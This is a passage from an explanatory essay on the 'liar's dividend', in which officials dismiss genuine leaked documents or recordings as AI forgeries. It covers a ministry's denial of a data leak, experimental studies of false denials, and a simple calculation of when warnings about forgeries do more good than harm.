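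On 28 July officials rejected the reports. The Siasat Daily's *Reports on cybersecurity incident incorrect* (2026) quotes them as saying there was "no evidence of any active cyber attack" and that most of the data was unclassified. They said some of it came from a breach between 2020 and 2022, and that the sellers had fabricated documents to look recent and confidential. They described all the documents as outdated.

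The papers could be both outdated and fabricated if the sellers had altered genuine old documents. Free Press Journal's *'Outdated & Unclassified'* supports this reading by describing the documents as "fabricated and manipulated". The 2020 dates on the samples fit the claim that the papers were old, but not the claim that the sellers had made them look recent. The sellers may have changed documents other than the samples, or added only the confidential markings.

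The officials' admission of an earlier breach is fairly credible because it embarrasses them. Their claims that there is no active attack and that most of the data is unclassified are harder to assess, because they don't establish what thieves took earlier or what the rest of the data was. The Week's *'No sensitive DRDO info was leaked'* (2026) presents the ministry's position as a much broader denial.

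An outsider with files from the earlier breach could check whether the sellers had changed them. The ministry could also have published one unclassified original beside the altered version. But to prove that a missile design was out of date, it would have had to reveal something about the current one, so it might have issued much the same statement whether or not it was being honest.

A denial is easier to trust when it includes a detail outsiders can check, such as the letterhead mistake the Nigerian presidential aide pointed out.

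### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in *Deep Fakes*. They argued that people who know how convincing deepfakes can be have a reason to doubt genuine recordings, and that someone caught on a genuine recording can use this doubt to avoid accountability.

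*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the argument as a calculation, in which a denial is more credible the more common people believe fabrication to be. The second ministry above denies 95% of forgeries and 60% of genuine leaks. If readers think that 5% of leaked memos are forged, its denial should raise their estimate of the chance that a particular memo is forged to about 8%, and if they think that 40% are forged, to about 51%.

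Readers who think forgeries are common are more likely to believe a ministry that dismisses a document as fake, even if the ministry is no more honest than before. They may be wrong about how common forgeries are. News reports about AI forgeries could therefore help a ministry lie about a genuine document even if few such forgeries exist.

A denial may also help the person making it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses international criminal trials, where a commander could respond to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone had cloned the audio. It argues that such a challenge can have procedural value even if the judges eventually reject it. A defendant who forces prosecutors to authenticate thousands of files might delay the trial by months.

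### Experiments on false denials

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some watched a video of the remarks and others read a text version based on the same clip.

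Some participants then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. One version stressed how hard it was to know the truth, with the wording "you can’t know what’s true these days with so much misinformation out there" (quoted in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*). Another blamed political opponents. A control group saw no response. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

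The first and fourth experiments, which used both text and video, allow the most direct comparison. The figures are changes in support, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth is hard to know | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Opponents are to blame | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

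In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. With either denial, that share fell to 32–34%. Across all the text experiments, support rose by an average of 0.17 for the first denial and 0.21 for the second. Even people from the opposing party became more supportive.

It is less clear that the denials worked by changing people's beliefs. Three experiments found no significant change in belief in the scandal. Participants in the fifth experiment were asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who believed so fell from 44% to 36% after the first denial and 35% after the second. Some participants may have supported a politician for fighting back without believing the denial.

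The third experiment is the most important for judging what AI has changed, because it compared the "truth is hard to know" response with a simple denial that did not mention misinformation, as well as with an apology. Blaming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a simple denial, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. Politicians could issue simple denials long before AI. Schiff and colleagues suggest that politicians may gain no more from blaming misinformation today than they used to gain from simple denials. They also suggest that simple denials may now work better than they used to, which their experiment could not test.

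A fact-check may cancel the support gained from a false denial. In an experiment by Schiff and colleagues, the gain disappeared when a fact-check followed the denial. This is weak evidence, because the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations to begin with. In real life, the fact-check might also come days later or never reach the people who saw the denial.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that false denials can work against video too. In their study, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, each watched a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

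Schiff and colleagues compared video denials with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology that confirmed the politician's misconduct, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The apology may have lowered the ratings by itself. The deepfake claim made people more likely to think someone had manipulated the video, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points).

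### Why documents are easy to disown

Leaked documents are closer to the text in these experiments than to the video, because anyone could have typed a memo, whereas a video lets viewers see and hear the politician. A false denial is therefore likely to work better against a genuine memo than against a genuine recording. However, the experiments didn't test official papers, and a letterhead might make a denial less convincing.

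The wording of the denials may explain part of the difference between text and video. People who saw a video read that it was a deepfake, which implies that somebody made one, while people who read a text only had to accept that a story was false. A denial of a leaked memo could say either that the memo was forged or that its contents were false.

False documents may also do less damage than false videos. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fake scandals about an innocent politician on 2,085 people. The videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. If people give little weight to a text about a scandal, a forged memo is less likely to ruin an innocent politician, but a guilty one can also dismiss a genuine memo more easily.

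Text can still persuade people about other matters, as GPT-3's propaganda articles did, so a forged assessment of a foreign war might persuade more people than a forged memo about a bribe.

### Genuine evidence called fake

Officials were dismissing genuine evidence as fake before language models became popular. Schiff and colleagues describe how Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, called images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 "fake photos". Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself making derogatory comments "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, responded to a written Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days".

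There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an official called a genuine government document AI-made and was later proved wrong. This is only weak evidence that such denials are rare. An official can usually call a document fake without mentioning AI, and a successful false denial would look like an ordinary exposure of a forgery. Disproving the denial would require the original file, a second copy or cryptographic proof.

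Doubts about AI can also cause trouble for officials. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a "proof of life" video while AI was making people unsure what was real, according to a *New York Times* report cited in the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*. Unlike a liar who tries to benefit from public doubt, Netanyahu was trying to overcome it.

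### Warnings that lower trust in everything

Warning people about forgeries may make them doubt genuine documents too. Grohmann and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 suggesting that people who are aware of misinformation can find accurate information less credible. Pfänder and Altay also found excessive scepticism about news, which is another reason to be careful with such warnings.

A warning's value depends on how many of the documents people see are forged. Suppose a general warning lowers the share of readers who accept a forged document by 20 percentage points, but also lowers the share who accept a genuine one by 5. If *f* is the share of documents that are forged and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warning does more good than harm only when:

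**20*f* > 5(1 − *f*), or *f* > 0.2**

By this calculation, the warning would help people reading supposed leaks from anonymous accounts if more than a fifth of those leaks were forged. The same warning on a government's own website would mostly do harm. If believing a forgery were ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine document, the threshold would fall to about 2.4%.

Training can make people more sceptical of false information without making them distrust true information. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined studies of "inoculation", which teaches people about manipulation before they encounter it. On average, the training lowered the perceived credibility of false information by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of true information by 0.20. Results varied widely between studies, so a particular course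 may not work.

Training people to spot manipulative language may not help much with forged documents, because a forged memo can be as dry as a real one. Lateral reading is probably a better skill to teach, since it has people look for evidence about the source. A specific correction should also cast less doubt on genuine documents than a general warning does. "This letter is forged because the governor's office did not issue it" gives readers no reason to doubt other letters from the governor.

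### Believed forgeries and dismissed truths

Dismissing a genuine document as fake can do as much harm as believing a forged one. Voters may punish an innocent minister because of a forgery, or keep a guilty one in office because they believe a false denial. The experiments measured different things, usually within minutes of people reading the material, so the sizes of these effects are hard to compare.

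False denials are easier to spread than forged documents. Most forgers struggle to find someone to spread their work, but journalists normally report a minister's response to a leak, so the denial reaches many of the same people as the leak. The minister doesn't need a forged document, a network of fake accounts or an AI model.

A minister who lies by calling a genuine memo fake takes a personal risk that an anonymous forger does not. If a recipient's copy later proves the memo genuine, the minister has to explain both the memo and the lie. That risk is smaller when the minister's own department holds the only original.
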